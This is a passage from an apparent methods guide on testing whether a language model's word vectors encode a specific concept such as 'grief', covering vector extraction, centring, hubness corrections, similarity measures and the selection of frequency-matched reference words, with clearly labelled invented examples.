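Models are rarely given isolated words in training, so extracting a vector from a word on its own is not a neutral choice. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared isolated words with words placed in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" and with each word's average vector over 50 sentences from the web. Context improved the prediction of every property, and the median share of variation explained rose by about 0.11. Averaging over sentences gave the best predictions.

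Schiekiera and colleagues found the opposite order. The mean correlation between choices and hidden states was 0.35 with 50 sentences, 0.43 with the question about meaning, and 0.46 with instructions like those in the choice task. Prompts about a single word may do well partly because they resemble the task. But FastText's similarities, which involve no prompt, also matched the hidden states better when the word was in a prompt (0.21) than in natural sentences (0.15). Natural sentences probably do worse because they mix a word's senses and topics. Neither study tested whether a neighbourhood is concept-specific, so it makes sense to report results from both a prompt and an average over sentences.

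A carrier sentence, which stays the same except for the word being tested, can itself suggest a semantic class. "She was overcome by grief" suggests that the last word names an emotion, whatever that word is, so "The word is grief" is safer. In a decoder, the context must come before the word, because the word's vector depends only on the word and the text before it.

A word's averaged vector also reflects the topics of the natural sentences it was taken from. If many of the 50 sentences for "grief" mention funerals, the vector may be close to "funeral" because of the sample rather than anything the model has learned about grief. The problem is worse if the same sentence supplies vectors for both words. One remedy is to repeat the analysis without sentences that contain any word on the associate list, though the remaining sentences will be less typical.

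Averaging does help with the scatter of common words' contextual vectors, which probably lowers their cosines with other words. Suppose the centre of a word's vectors has length 1, each sentence adds an unrelated component with squared length s², and we average n sentences. The word's cosines then shrink by a factor of about:

1 / √(1 + s²/n)

With invented values of s² = 1 for a rare word and s² = 3 for a common one, a single sentence gives factors of 0.71 and 0.50, so the common word would lose far more neighbours than it should. With 50 sentences, the factors are 0.99 and 0.97, and the difference almost disappears. Every word should have the same number of sentences, or rare words will have noisier averages because less text was available.

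### Words of several tokens

"Grief" may be a single token, while a rarer word such as "bereavement" may be several. Both Schiekiera and colleagues and Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged the vectors of a word's tokens. Averaging uses the whole word, but it makes words that share a token look more alike. Suppose two unrelated words each have two tokens, one of which they share, and the three different tokens have input vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. The averages then have a cosine of 0.5 because of the shared token alone.

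In a decoder, the last token's hidden state is a reasonable alternative, because it is the only one computed from the whole word. But the last token is often an ending such as "ment", so the word's nearest neighbours may include other words with that ending. Restricting the study to single-token words avoids both problems, but it excludes most rare words, because tokenizers tend to keep only common words whole. Shani and colleagues report that their results held under different prompts and ways of combining tokens. This is reassuring for broad categories, but finer distinctions may be more sensitive to these choices.

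### Which words can be neighbours

A word's nearest neighbours can only come from the list of candidates the researcher chooses. The model's whole token table is a poor choice because it includes code fragments, but a short list can exclude too much. Schiekiera and colleagues' study used 5,000 common nouns, which excludes the verb "mourn", the adjective "bereaved" and rare nouns like "keening".

The size of the vocabulary also changes what a score means. If 30 of 5,000 candidates are on the associate list for "grief", a random neighbour has a 0.6% chance of being one of them. If the same 30 are among 50,000 candidates, the chance is 0.06%. A sensible vocabulary includes all the associates of the target and the reference words, covers a wide range of frequencies and parts of speech, and keeps only one form of each word, so that "griefs" can't count as a neighbour of "grief".

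### Anisotropy and centring

In many models the vectors point in broadly the same direction, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. Researchers call this anisotropy. They first treated it as a defect, but Bernas and colleagues cite later studies that question this view, partly because some measures of anisotropy were unreliable and partly because vectors that form clusters cannot also be spread perfectly evenly. A shared direction can still reorder a word's neighbours, as in the earlier example with "outcome" and "keening".

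The usual remedy is centring. The researcher averages all N vectors in the vocabulary and subtracts the result from each:

m = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

centred v = v − m

Take an invented vocabulary of four words with two numbers each. The average of the four vectors is (4, 0).

| Word | Vector (invented) | Cosine with "grief" | Centred vector | Cosine with "grief" after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
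| grief | (4, 1) | – | (0, 1) | – |
| sorrow | (4, 3) | 0.92 | (0, 3) | 1.00 |
| outcome | (5, 0) | 0.97 | (1, 0) | 0.00 |
| carburettor | (3, −4) | 0.39 | (−1, −4) | −0.97 |

Before centring, the nearest neighbour of "grief" is "outcome", because both vectors lie close to the shared direction. After centring, it is "sorrow", because the vectors for "grief" and "sorrow" differ from the average in the same way.

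The shared part can be measured as |m|² divided by the average squared length of the vectors, which is 16/23, or 70%, in the table. If all vectors had the same length, this ratio would equal the average cosine over all pairs, including each word paired with itself. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, report a median of 88% across fourteen models, with a range from 27% to 93%. They used image models and pictures of written words, and each vector was the difference between a model's response to a word and its response to a scrambled version of that word. Language models may differ, but the calculation is easy to repeat for any model.

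Centring makes a word's vector depend on the rest of the vocabulary. Without "carburettor", the average in the example becomes (4.33, 1.33), the centred cosine of "grief" with "sorrow" falls to −0.55, and "outcome" is again the nearest neighbour, with a cosine of 0.32. In Gjølbye and colleagues' study, 43 words belonged to two vocabularies and had different vectors in each, although the pictures were identical. A single word has little effect in a vocabulary of thousands, but the overall mix of words still matters. Centring over a list of emotion words would remove what those words have in common, including part of the meaning of "grief".

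Some evidence suggests that centring helps in language models. Schiekiera and colleagues used measures of similarity from FastText, BERT, other language models and the model's own choices to predict the cosines between its hidden states. On words held out from the fitting, these predictors explained 50% of the variation without centring and 59% with it. Centred cosines therefore have more in common with other measures of similarity, but this doesn't guarantee that the ten nearest neighbours are better.

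### Removing the leading principal components

Centring removes a part that all vectors share equally. Mu and Viswanath (2018), in *All-but-the-Top*, also removed the directions in which the centred vectors vary most, known as the leading principal components. If u₁ to u_D are these directions, each of length 1, the corrected vector is:

v′ = (v − m) − [u₁ · (v − m)] u₁ − … − [u_D · (v − m)] u_D

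They suggested removing about one direction for every 100 dimensions, so three for a 300-dimensional vector. This improved static vectors on tests of word similarity, categorisation and analogy, and on sentence comparisons.

They also found that the leading directions partly reflected word frequency, which agrees with the results from shuffled text. But a leading direction may also reflect a large difference in meaning, such as that between people and objects. Before removing a direction, the researcher should correlate the words' positions along it with their Zipf values and read the words at both ends. If one end consists of emotion words, removing the direction could damage the neighbourhood being tested.

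### Discounting the length of common words' vectors

A correction for the opposite problem, cosines that are too low for common words in BERT, comes from Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*. They observed that common words have longer contextual vectors, and multiplied each length by a factor α that is smaller for more common words:

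adjusted cosine = (v · w) / (α_v |v| × α_w |w|) = cos(v, w) / (α_v α_w)

This corrected the underestimation on a dataset of words in context. The explanation based on vector length is doubtful, since the ordinary cosine ignores length. The formula raises the similarity of common words by an amount fitted to their frequency.

The target's α is the same for every candidate neighbour, so only the candidates' own α values can change their order. Suppose, with invented figures, that "sorrow" has a cosine of 0.58 with "grief" and an α of 0.95, while "outcome" has 0.50 and 0.80. Dividing each cosine by the candidate's α gives 0.61 and 0.63, so "outcome" moves ahead. This reordering may be right for single BERT vectors, but it would worsen the distortion in static vectors.

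### Reducing hubs

Some corrections target hubs directly. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, combined two of them. The first, which they call f-norm, works on one position of the vectors at a time:

1. Rank all the items by their value in that position.
2. Draw the same number of random values from a standard normal distribution and rank those too.
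3. Replace each item's value with the random value of the same rank.
4. After doing this for every position, scale each vector to length 1.

This keeps the order of the items in each position but gives all positions the same spread, so a few extreme positions can no longer dominate the similarity.

The other method, mutual proximity, ranks distances from both words in a pair. In a simple version, the similarity of x and y is the share of words that are farther from x than y is, multiplied by the share that are farther from y than x is. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99.9% of words are farther from "grief" than "sorrow" is, and 99.9% are farther from "sorrow" than "grief" is. "Outcome" is even closer to "grief", with 99.95% of words farther away, but it is a hub, close to many words, so only 90% of words are farther from it than "grief" is. The similarity to "grief" is then about 0.998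 for "sorrow" and 0.90 for "outcome", so "outcome" now ranks below "sorrow".

Nielsen and Hansen tested the methods on vectors for whole texts, using each text's neighbours to assign it a topic. With one pretrained model and a collection of newsgroup posts, the combination cut hubness by about 75% and reduced the share of misclassified posts from 31.8% to 28.9%, a relative drop of about 9%. On two other collections, where hubness was already low, the errors hardly changed. Nielsen and Hansen suspect that the transformation does more harm than good when there are few hubs, which is another reason to count the hubs first.

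Mutual proximity alone left some large hubs, which were posts that were empty or contained only spaces. Adding f-norm removed these hubs. In a word vocabulary, deleting such items is simpler and doesn't change the other vectors.

### Replacing the cosine

Instead of correcting the vectors, one can change how to compare them. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Word Similarity*, measure similarity by how easily a classifier confuses two words. They collect sentences for each word in a chosen set, extract the word's contextual vectors from BERT, and train a logistic regression to name the word from its vector. The similarity of a word c to a target t is then the probability that the classifier assigns to c when it receives a vector v for t:

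P(c | v) = exp(a_c · v + b_c) / Σ exp(a_j · v + b_j)

Training sets the weights a and the constant b for each word, and the sum runs over all words in the set. If the set is "red", "green" and "blue", the vector for "burgundy" should give "red" a high probability. If the target word is in the set, the researcher ignores the probability of that word.

The table compares the method with cosine similarity on three sets of word pairs that people rated. MEN and WordSim353 mainly reflect association, while SimLex reflects similarity.

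| Collection | Correlation with human ratings: cosine | Correlation with human ratings: confusion |
|---|---|---|
| MEN | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| WordSim353 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| SimLex | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Confusion can also differ by direction, as human judgements do. The classifier was more likely to take "cat" for "animal" than "animal" for "cat".

These gains were measured over whole collections, so they don't show whether the effect of frequency became smaller. The classifier can use any feature that helps identify a word, including its frequency or spelling. If common words have more training sentences, their constants b will tend to be higher, which raises their probability for every target. The probabilities also add up to 1, so adding "anguish" to the set may lower the score of "sorrow" even though neither vector has changed.

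Ai (2026) proposes a simpler substitute, recos, in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*. It divides the dot product by the largest value that rearranging the entries within each vector could produce. Two vectors with a positive dot product score 1 if their entries have the same order, even when the vectors are not proportional. Recos matched human ratings better than the cosine in tests on sentence pairs with eleven models. Those tests did not cover the neighbourhoods of single words, and the formula does not correct for frequency.

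### Why corrections don't replace matched reference words

If a correction removed the influence of frequency, finding reference words as common as "grief" might seem unnecessary. One could correct the vectors, list the target's neighbours and infer its meaning from them. This would also be convenient for targets with few good matches.

But these corrections remove an average effect. A direction that tracks frequency across 20,000 words may track it poorly among emotion words, and frequency may affect a particular word more or less than average. Even if words and their neighbours no longer had correlated frequencies across the vocabulary, frequency could still influence the neighbours of "grief" by an unknown amount.

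A correction can also remove too much. Everyday words such as "sad" are more common than formal ones such as "bereavement", and this difference in use is part of what the words mean. A method that removes everything associated with frequency will remove some of that meaning, which may make the corrected list look less specific to grief.

Reference words help account for any frequency effect that remains after correction. If "grief" and a reference word are equally common and go through the same correction, the remaining effect should be similar in both neighbourhoods, so it largely cancels out in the comparison and the researcher does not need to know its size. Using many reference words helps because two equally common words can still be affected differently. The correction is still useful because it can remove hubs that would otherwise fill places in every list and hide a real difference.

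### Fixing the choices in advance

The settings should be fixed before anyone looks at the neighbours of the target. If the researcher wants to tune them, they can use a separate set of words that includes neither the target nor its reference words. A plan for "grief" might look like this:

| Choice | Main analysis | Alternatives to report |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | hidden state | input table |
| Layer | 70% depth | 30% and 50% depth |
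| Context | average of 50 sentences | question about the word's meaning |
| Several tokens | average | single-token words only |
| Candidate neighbours | 20,000 words, one form each | the 5,000 most common of these |
| Similarity | cosine after centring | no centring; leading components removed |

Even this short plan allows 84 combinations, though the input table needs no choice of layer or context. Someone who tried them all would probably find one in which "grief" did better than its reference words by luck. Changing one setting at a time gives eight results to report beside the main one, and the reference words must go through every change too. If "grief" stands out in nearly all of them, the conclusion doesn't depend on a lucky choice of settings. If it stands out only at 70% depth with natural sentences, the claim should be limited to that layer and that kind of context, and the researcher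 should check whether the topics of the sentences produced the result.

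## Choosing matched reference words

When a reference word matches the target on a variable such as frequency, that variable is unlikely to explain any difference between their neighbours. Matching does not control for variables that the researcher left out.

Wu, Zheng and Chuang (2024), in *Homophone2Vec*, tested whether Chinese characters that sound alike also have similar vectors. The average cosine between two characters with the same sound and tone was 0.233, which means little without a comparison. When they replaced one character of each pair with the character closest to it in frequency, the average fell to 0.220. Frequency probably doesn't explain the difference of 0.013, because it was almost the same in both comparisons. Shared written components are a more plausible explanation, and the replacement characters were not matched on these. For example, 鱼 ("fish") and 渔 ("to fish")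 sound the same and share a component, and the model that produced the vectors used information about the parts of characters.

### Which variables to match

| Variable | How it can change the neighbours | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | affects the amount of training and the vector's direction | always |
| Length in letters | goes with rarity and with the number of word parts | when better data on word structure are missing |
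| Token count | affects how the researcher builds the word's vector | language models |
| Part of speech | nouns and adjectives occur in different grammatical surroundings | whenever the vocabulary mixes them |
| Number of senses | one vector mixes the contexts of several meanings | static vectors and averages over sentences |
| Concreteness | words for objects and for ideas occur in different kinds of sentence | when reference words come from several classes |
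| Spread over documents | a few texts can supply most of a word's contexts | rare words and automatically generated text |

Many developers don't publish their training text, so researchers often take frequencies from wordfreq, a library that combines counts from Wikipedia, books, newspapers and websites. There is some evidence that this works on average, though an individual word's value may be far off. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) generated English sentences with common, rare and very rare words and measured the probabilities that seven language models assigned to them. In every model, the average log probability per word fell steadily as the words' Zipf values in wordfreq fell.

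Tokenizers split rare words into more pieces, so word frequency and token count are correlated. White and Arase's sentences had about eight words each, but those with common words averaged 9.7 tokens and those with very rare words averaged 14.0. Matching words on frequency therefore brings their token counts closer together without making them equal.

The number of senses matters because a word has only k nearest neighbours, however many senses it has. Francis, Rabinovich and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cognitive Factors in Lexical Decline*, used a historical thesaurus to count meanings in the early nineteenth century and found ten for "institution" but only one for "ignominious". If a static vector mixes ten meanings, fewer of the k neighbours are left for associates of any one meaning. "Grief" could then score higher than a reference word with many senses simply because its neighbours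 are divided among fewer meanings.

A word can also be frequent without being widespread. In a collection of tweets, Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *From sunblock to softblock*, found about 130,000 occurrences of "theweatherchannel" in 2016 and none in the next five years. All of them came from the same automatic message. The simplest measure of spread is the number of documents that contain the word. Francis and colleagues used a finer one, contextual diversity, which compares the words directly beside w with the words of the language as a whole:

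D(w) = Σ P(c | w) × log [P(c | w) / P(c)]

contextual diversity = exp(−D(w))

Here P(c) is the overall share of word c in the text, and P(c | w) is its share among the words beside w. If the two were equal for every c, D would be 0 and the diversity 1. If w occurred beside only one word, and that word made up a thousandth of the text, the diversity would be 0.001. "Amok" is close to this case because it nearly always follows "run".

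### From the vocabulary to a reference set

The procedure starts from the list of candidate words that the researcher fixed along with the layer and the similarity measure:

1. Remove the target's relatives ("griefs", "grieve", "grievous"), every word on its associate list, and its synonyms in a thesaurus.
2. Set a tolerance for each matching variable, such as 0.2 points on the Zipf scale.
3. Keep the words that are within every tolerance of the target.
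4. Take the closest of these words, or draw some at random.
5. Compare the chosen words with the target on each variable, and repeat step 4 if they differ too much on average.

LexOPS, a free program for choosing words for experiments, does much of this automatically. In *LexOPS* (2020), Taylor, Beith and Sereno give the example of replacing "butterfly" in a sentence with a word that people learn later. The new word must have the same length and part of speech, a Zipf value within 0.2 of that of "butterfly", and a concreteness rating within 0.25 on a five-point scale. People must also learn it at the age of nine or later. The program searches more than 260,000 strings and returns four: "satellite", "orchestra", "champagne" and "machinery". Each added condition shrinks the pool, so it helps to leave out variables that are unlikely to matter.

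To find the closest candidates, the researcher combines the variables into one distance between a reference word r and the target t:

distance(r, t) = √( Σ [(value of r − value of t) / s]² )

The sum runs over the numerical variables, and s is each variable's standard deviation in the vocabulary. Without dividing by s, a difference of three letters would count for far more than a tenfold difference in frequency. Suppose, with invented figures, that s is 0.8 for Zipf values and 2.7 for length. "Shame", with five letters and an invented Zipf value of 4.4, is at a distance of 0.38 from "grief", which also has five letters and has a Zipf value of 4.1. "Jealousy", with eight letters and a Zipf value of 3.7, is at a distance of 1.22.

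Choosing the reference words closest to the target word in frequency, class and spelling gives the best match. Drawing them at random from a wider pool gives a looser match, but the researcher can repeat the draw to see how much the result depends on which words were chosen.

### Checking the balance

The usual check is the standardized difference, the gap between the averages of two groups divided by their typical spread:

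d = (mean of reference words − mean of targets) / √[(s₁² + s₀²) / 2]

Here s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the two groups. The measure comes from medical research, where treated and untreated patients have to be comparable. It can be used to compare variables in different units, and it doesn't depend on group size, as *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* points out. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010) recommends using the same standard deviation before and after matching, since otherwise a change in d could come from a change in the spread. A single target word has no spread, so for "grief" the natural choice is the standard deviation in the vocabulary.

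*Early Parenting Program as Intervention Strategy for Emotional Distress in First-Time Mothers* notes that there is no agreed limit on imbalance and cites both 0.10 and 0.25 from earlier work. These limits come from studies of people, and a small imbalance in frequency may matter more in a model whose neighbourhoods depend strongly on frequency.

Reference words can match a word's frequency on average even when none of them matches it individually. Two reference words with Zipf values of 3.1 and 5.1 average 4.1, the same as "grief", but neither is close to "grief" in frequency. Setting a tolerance for each word prevents this. Comparing the averages of the squared values as well, which *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* also recommends, would reveal the mismatch.

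Many researchers use a significance test instead and treat the words as matched if the result is not significant. In *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (2016), Sassenhagen and Alday explain why this is a mistake. A significance test uses a sample to draw conclusions about a larger population, but the researcher already knows the frequency of every word in the experiment and isn't interested in any others. The test also misses large differences when there are few words. With 20 words in each group and a true difference of half a standard deviation, a t-test would detect it only about a third of the time. Discarding words to match the groups can even make the result non-significant without improving the balance, because a smaller sample is less likely to give a significant result.

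The mistake is common. In recent issues of a journal on language and the brain, Sassenhagen and Alday found 86 articles that reported such known properties of their words or participants. Of these, 58 tested the properties for significance, and 47 took a non-significant result as evidence of a match. Sassenhagen and Alday recommend reporting averages, spreads and standardized differences, and including the matching variables in the final statistical analysis to account for any remaining imbalance.

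### Matching pairs or whole sets

With many targets, one could match each target with its own reference word, or only match the two sets' averages and ranges roughly. Francis and colleagues argue for pairs. They compared words that fell out of use between 1800 and 2010 with words whose frequency stayed about the same, partly to find out whether the declining words had started with fewer meanings. Common words have more meanings anyway, so if both sets ran from rare to very common words, this variation could hide a small difference between declining and stable words of the same frequency.

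Random samples of stable words had been two to three times as frequent as the declining words, so Francis and colleagues paired each declining word with a stable word of the same part of speech, within 10% of its initial frequency and within two letters of its length. The total lengths of the two sets could differ by at most one letter. They then tested the differences within pairs, which makes use of the close match.

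Pairs also have a disadvantage, because one odd partner can decide the result for its target. Giving each target several reference words reduces this risk, and is the obvious design for a single target such as "grief". Each reference word has to match the target individually, so two of them may differ more from each other than either does from the target. In LexOPS's *The Generate Pipeline*, for example, one set consists of words within 0.2 Zipf points of "relent", so two of them could be 0.4 apart. This does no harm as long as the researcher compares each one with the target.

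### The matching designs of two neologism studies

Two studies of new words (neologisms) used matching to compare neighbourhoods. Both tested whether new words tend to appear in sparse regions of the vector space, where few words have similar vectors, and whether they tend to do so among words that are becoming more common.

In the first, Ryskina, Rabinovich and colleagues (2020), in *Where New Words Are Born*, selected 1,000 nouns that were more than 20 times as frequent in American texts from 1990–2012 as in texts from 1800–1989. They trained word2vec on each period and rotated the modern vectors to line up with the historical ones, so that they could see where each new word would have been before it became common. Each neologism then needed a control word, which is their term for a reference word, that met three conditions:

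- The neologism's modern frequency was between 0.75 and 1.25 times the control word's historical frequency.
- The two words differed by at most two letters in length.
- The control word's frequency had not clearly risen or fallen over 18 decades. The rank correlation between decade and frequency had to be between −0.1 and 0.1.

Length was easy to measure and stood in for other properties, such as the number of word parts, concreteness and whether the word is a borrowing. The third condition excluded words that had the right frequency only because their topic had recently become popular. It was so strict that the researchers could match only 720 of the 1,000 neologisms with a control word. They then compared the neologisms and control words as two sets.

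The stability condition also creates part of the difference in growth between the neighbours of neologisms and those of control words. Words on the same topic tend to become more or less frequent together, so a control word with a stable frequency will often have neighbours with stable frequencies. When Ryskina and colleagues repeated the analysis with control words that met only the first two conditions, the difference became smaller but did not disappear.

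The 2026 study by Ryskina and colleagues extended the method to Twitter and to contextual vectors, and changed the matching conditions. The frequency ranks of the two words, each as a percentage of its vocabulary's size, could differ by at most one percentage point, and their lengths by at most three characters. The cosine between their word2vec vectors had to be at least 0.4. The study no longer required a stable history.

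The researchers assigned the partners with a maximum bipartite matching algorithm, which finds as many pairs as possible but does not look for the closest ones. Suppose that "sitcom" could be paired with "cinema" or "comedy", but "pager" only with "cinema". Pairing "sitcom" with "cinema" would leave "pager" without a partner, so the algorithm pairs "sitcom" with "comedy" and "pager" with "cinema". Even with this method, only 557 of 746 neologisms from published writing and 231 of 459 from Twitter were paired. Ryskina and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the others may affect the findings.

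The cosine condition helps match words on meaning and grammar without hand labelling. The pairs include "e-mail" with "message", "cringiest" with "silliest" and "bruhhhhh" with "niceeeee". The condition can match words like "bruhhhhh" that dictionaries of semantic classes and concreteness ratings are unlikely to cover. But it doesn't reliably match part of speech, since it also allowed "dysfunction" with "functional".

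The researchers used the same word2vec space to choose the control words and to count their neighbours, which could bias the comparison. A word that is close to one other word tends to be close to many, for the same reason that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. Control words chosen for their closeness to a neologism could therefore have dense neighbourhoods even if neologisms were no more isolated than other words. The condition also excludes the most isolated neologisms, which have no word within a cosine of 0.4, and this would make neologisms look less isolated than they are. The two biases work in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown. The 2020 study also found fewer neighbours around neologisms when it did not apply this condition, which is some reassurance.

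In a test of "grief", requiring reference words to have a minimum cosine with "grief" would mostly hide a real difference. If "funeral" has a cosine of 0.7 with "grief", and a reference word has a cosine of 0.4 with "grief" but no other connection to "funeral", then the cosine between the reference word and "funeral" is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. It would be 0 if the reference word were at right angles to "grief". The higher the required cosine, the more neighbours the reference word will share with "grief", and the harder it is for "grief" to stand out.

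It is better to choose the reference words in one space and test them in another. Ryskina and colleagues partly did this by using the word2vec pairs to compare vectors from the language model RoBERTa. But models trained on similar text have similar neighbourhoods, so some of the problem remains. Matching words on meaning with a dictionary or human ratings would be more independent.

### How wide the frequency window should be

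The studies differ enormously in how close two frequencies have to be:

| Design | Rule | Largest frequency ratio allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Francis and colleagues | within 10% | about 1.1 |
| Ryskina and colleagues, 2020 | within 25% | about 1.3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, "butterfly" | within 0.2 Zipf points | 1.6 |
| White and Arase | in the same window | 6 to 100 |
| Ryskina and colleagues, 2026 | ranks within one percentile | depends on the rank |

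White and Arase's windows are wide because they are meant to separate common words (3.5 to 5.5 on the Zipf scale) from rare ones (2.4 to 3.2) and very rare ones (1.2 to 2.2). Two words in the first window can differ in frequency by a factor of 100, so sharing a window would not make them a good match for a neighbourhood test.

A fixed window in ranks allows larger frequency ratios between common words than between rare ones. In a vocabulary of about 99,000 words, one percentile is 990 ranks. If a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, the words at ranks 100 and 1,090 differ in frequency by a factor of about 11, while those at ranks 50,000 and 50,990 differ by about 2%. A fixed window on the Zipf scale allows the same ratio for common and rare words.

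The right width for the frequency band depends on how strongly frequency affects the model's neighbourhoods. In the invented data from the earlier frequency diagnostic, the average Zipf value of a word's neighbours rose by about 0.5 for each one-point rise in the word's own Zipf value. At that rate, a mismatch of 0.4 would shift the neighbours' average by about 0.2, which is tolerable if some reference words are more frequent than the target and others are less frequent.

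### A reference set for "grief"

The table applies the procedure to "grief". Each reference word must be a single-token noun within 0.4 Zipf points and three letters of "grief". All Zipf values and token counts are invented.

| Candidate | Zipf value (invented) | Letters | Tokens (invented) | Class | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **grief** | 4.1 | 5 | 1 | emotion | target |
| shame | 4.4 | 5 | 1 | emotion | keep |
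| pride | 4.4 | 5 | 1 | emotion | keep |
| envy | 3.8 | 4 | 1 | emotion | keep |
| jealousy | 3.7 | 8 | 1 | emotion | keep |
| outcome | 4.3 | 7 | 1 | event | keep |
| belief | 4.4 | 6 | 1 | thought | keep |
| oath | 3.8 | 4 | 1 | promise | keep |
| era | 3.9 | 3 | 1 | period | keep |
| sadness | 3.8 | 7 | 1 | emotion | reject: on the associate list |
| mourning | 3.7 | 8 | 1 | emotion | reject: near-synonym |
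| remorse | 3.2 | 7 | 1 | emotion | reject: too rare |
| fear | 5.0 | 4 | 1 | emotion | reject: too common |
| ashamed | 4.1 | 7 | 1 | emotion | reject: adjective |
| resentment | 3.7 | 10 | 2 | emotion | reject: too long, two tokens |

A tolerance of 0.2 would have excluded all four emotion words, the only reference words that can show whether "grief" differs from other emotions. "Mourning" is not on the invented associate list, so only the thesaurus check removes it. Excluding it also limits the claim, because even if "grief" stands out from all eight reference words, its vector may be no different from that of "mourning".

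The reference words have an average Zipf value of 4.09. Dividing the difference from 4.1 by the invented standard deviation of 0.8 gives d = −0.02. Their average length is 5.25 letters, so d = 0.25 / 2.7 = 0.09. If the first random draw had contained "routine" and "premise" instead of "oath" and "era", the average length would have been 6.1 letters and d would have been 0.42, so the researcher would have drawn again. Eight words keep the example short, but a real test would need more.

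### How matching fails

As with the frequency diagnostic, word counts can mislead if they come from a different kind of text than the vectors were trained on. Wu and colleagues could not access the training text for their vectors and list a possible mismatch as a limitation. One safeguard is to look up the target and its reference words in two or three different collections and drop any reference word whose frequency matches the target's in only one.

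Some frequency lists count lemmas, adding up all the forms of a word under its dictionary entry. "Griefs" would then be given the Zipf value of "grief", 4.1 instead of 2.0 in the invented figures, and seem more than 100 times as common as it is. A static model learns a separate vector for each form, so the relevant count is that of the form. White and Arase checked frequencies by form, with separate values for "walks", "walked" and "walking".

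Matching is difficult at both extremes of frequency. Few nouns are as common as "time", so a narrow frequency range around it may contain almost no candidates. Rare words are plentiful, but their counts are unreliable. If a word occurs five times in a corpus, chance can easily change the count by two, so a tolerance of 10% is meaningless. Rare words may also lack concreteness ratings or a recorded number of senses.

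White and Arase ran into this problem with constructions that allow only certain verbs or adjectives. When fewer than ten suitable words fell within a frequency window, their program added the words closest to it in frequency. In one construction, none of the key words in the supposedly very rare grammatical sentences fell within the very rare window. They reported the share of key words that fell within the intended window and treated the affected constructions with caution. In a neighbourhood test, the researcher can widen the tolerance and report the imbalance, or accept that the target word can't be tested.

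Overmatching, which means matching on a consequence of the meaning under test, can be as harmful as matching on too little. "Grief" appears in texts about death because of what it means, and those texts also make "funeral" and "widow" its neighbours. If reference words had to occur in the same documents as "grief", only words like "bereavement" would be left, and "grief" would fail the test even if its vector represented the concept perfectly.

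Whether to match on contextual diversity is less clear, because a word may have a narrow range of contexts either because of its meaning or because the corpus happens to contain few texts that use it. Frequency also depends partly on meaning, since people mention some things more often than others. But the experiments with shuffled text showed that frequency can affect a vector independently of meaning, so it is a rival explanation for a word's neighbours. When it is unclear whether to match on a variable, the researcher can run the test with and without matching on it and report both results.

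The last failure is choosing reference words after seeing their neighbours. If 40 words pass all the tolerances and "grief" is no different from their average, a researcher can still make "grief" stand out by picking the ten words with the fewest neighbours about loss, and the balance check will show nothing wrong. The bias can also be unintentional, as when someone drops "shame" because its neighbours "look too much like grief". "Outcome" should likewise stay in the set, even though it is a hub and a neighbour of "grief", because no matching rule excludes it.

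A written rule prevents this. The *Pre-analysis protocol for an observational study on the effects of adolescent sports* (2022) is a good model. The researchers planned to try ten limits on how many people from one group could be matched with each person from the other, and to keep the version with the fewest standardized differences between 0.1 and 0.2. If every version left some variable at 0.2 or more, they would declare the matching a failure. This search is harmless because it uses only background variables, not the outcome. The equivalent for words is to write a script containing the tolerances, the exclusions and the starting number for the random draw, and to run it before calculating any neighbours.

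## Telling a concept from its semantic class

Half of the reference words for "grief" are emotion words and half are not, because the two halves test different claims. If "grief" has more emotion words among its neighbours than equally common words such as "outcome" and "era" do, frequency can't explain the difference. But "shame" would pass the same test, so the difference shows only that the vector encodes "grief" as an emotion word.

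### Why matched frequency is not enough

Imagine a space in which all emotion words are interchangeable. The vocabulary has 40 of them, including "grief", and all the figures are invented. Each emotion word's vector is the sum of a class part of length 1, which all 40 words share, and an individual part of length 0.3, which points in a random direction. The individual parts are at right angles to the class part and to one another, so any two emotion words have a cosine of:

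1 / (1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.92

Random directions are only roughly at right angles, so the cosines vary slightly around this value. If the cosines between emotion words and all other words are near 0, the ten nearest neighbours of "grief" are all emotion words. Its neighbour purity, the share of a word's k nearest neighbours that belong to its own class, is then 100%. But only chance determines which ten of the other 39 emotion words are on the list. Swapping the vectors of "grief" and "envy" would not make the space a worse description of English.

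A test that matched only frequency would still find a difference. Suppose that four of the emotion words, "sorrow", "sadness", "anguish" and "pain", are on the associate list for "grief". Each has a 10 in 39 chance of being among the neighbours of "grief", so the expected number of associates among those neighbours is 4 × 10/39, or about 1. The expected number is 0 for "outcome" and "era", and a gap like this would be highly significant over many targets. For "shame" it is also about 1, so a comparison with "shame" would correctly find nothing specific to "grief".

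### An associate list that separates the members

A comparison with same-class reference words can also miss a real difference if most words on the associate list suit any unpleasant emotion. In the invented example from the start, "grief", "shame" and "jealousy" each had four neighbours on the list, even though only "grief" had neighbours connected with death ("funeral" and "widow").

The remedy is to drop any associate that the same source links to the reference words from the same class. If the source is a database of free associations, the researcher can compare how many people gave each word for each cue. The figures in the table are invented, and a word is kept if people gave it at least five times as often for "grief" as for either reference word.

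| Associate | Given for "grief", per 100 people (invented) | Given for "shame" (invented) | Given for "jealousy" (invented) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sadness | 18 | 7 | 5 | drop |
| pain | 9 | 6 | 6 | drop |
| loss | 14 | 1 | 1 | keep |
| funeral | 11 | 0 | 0 | keep |
| widow | 4 | 0 | 0 | keep |

Suppose this rule reduces the full list to "funeral", "widow", "tears" and "loss". The lead of "grief" over words from other classes then splits into two parts:

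class part = average of same-class words − average of other words

concept part = "grief" − average of same-class words

| Neighbours on the list (invented) | Full list | Trimmed list |
|---|---|---|
| grief | 4 | 2 |
| shame and jealousy, average | 4 | 0 |
| outcome and belief, average | 0 | 0 |
| Class part | 4 | 0 |
| Concept part | 0 | 2 |

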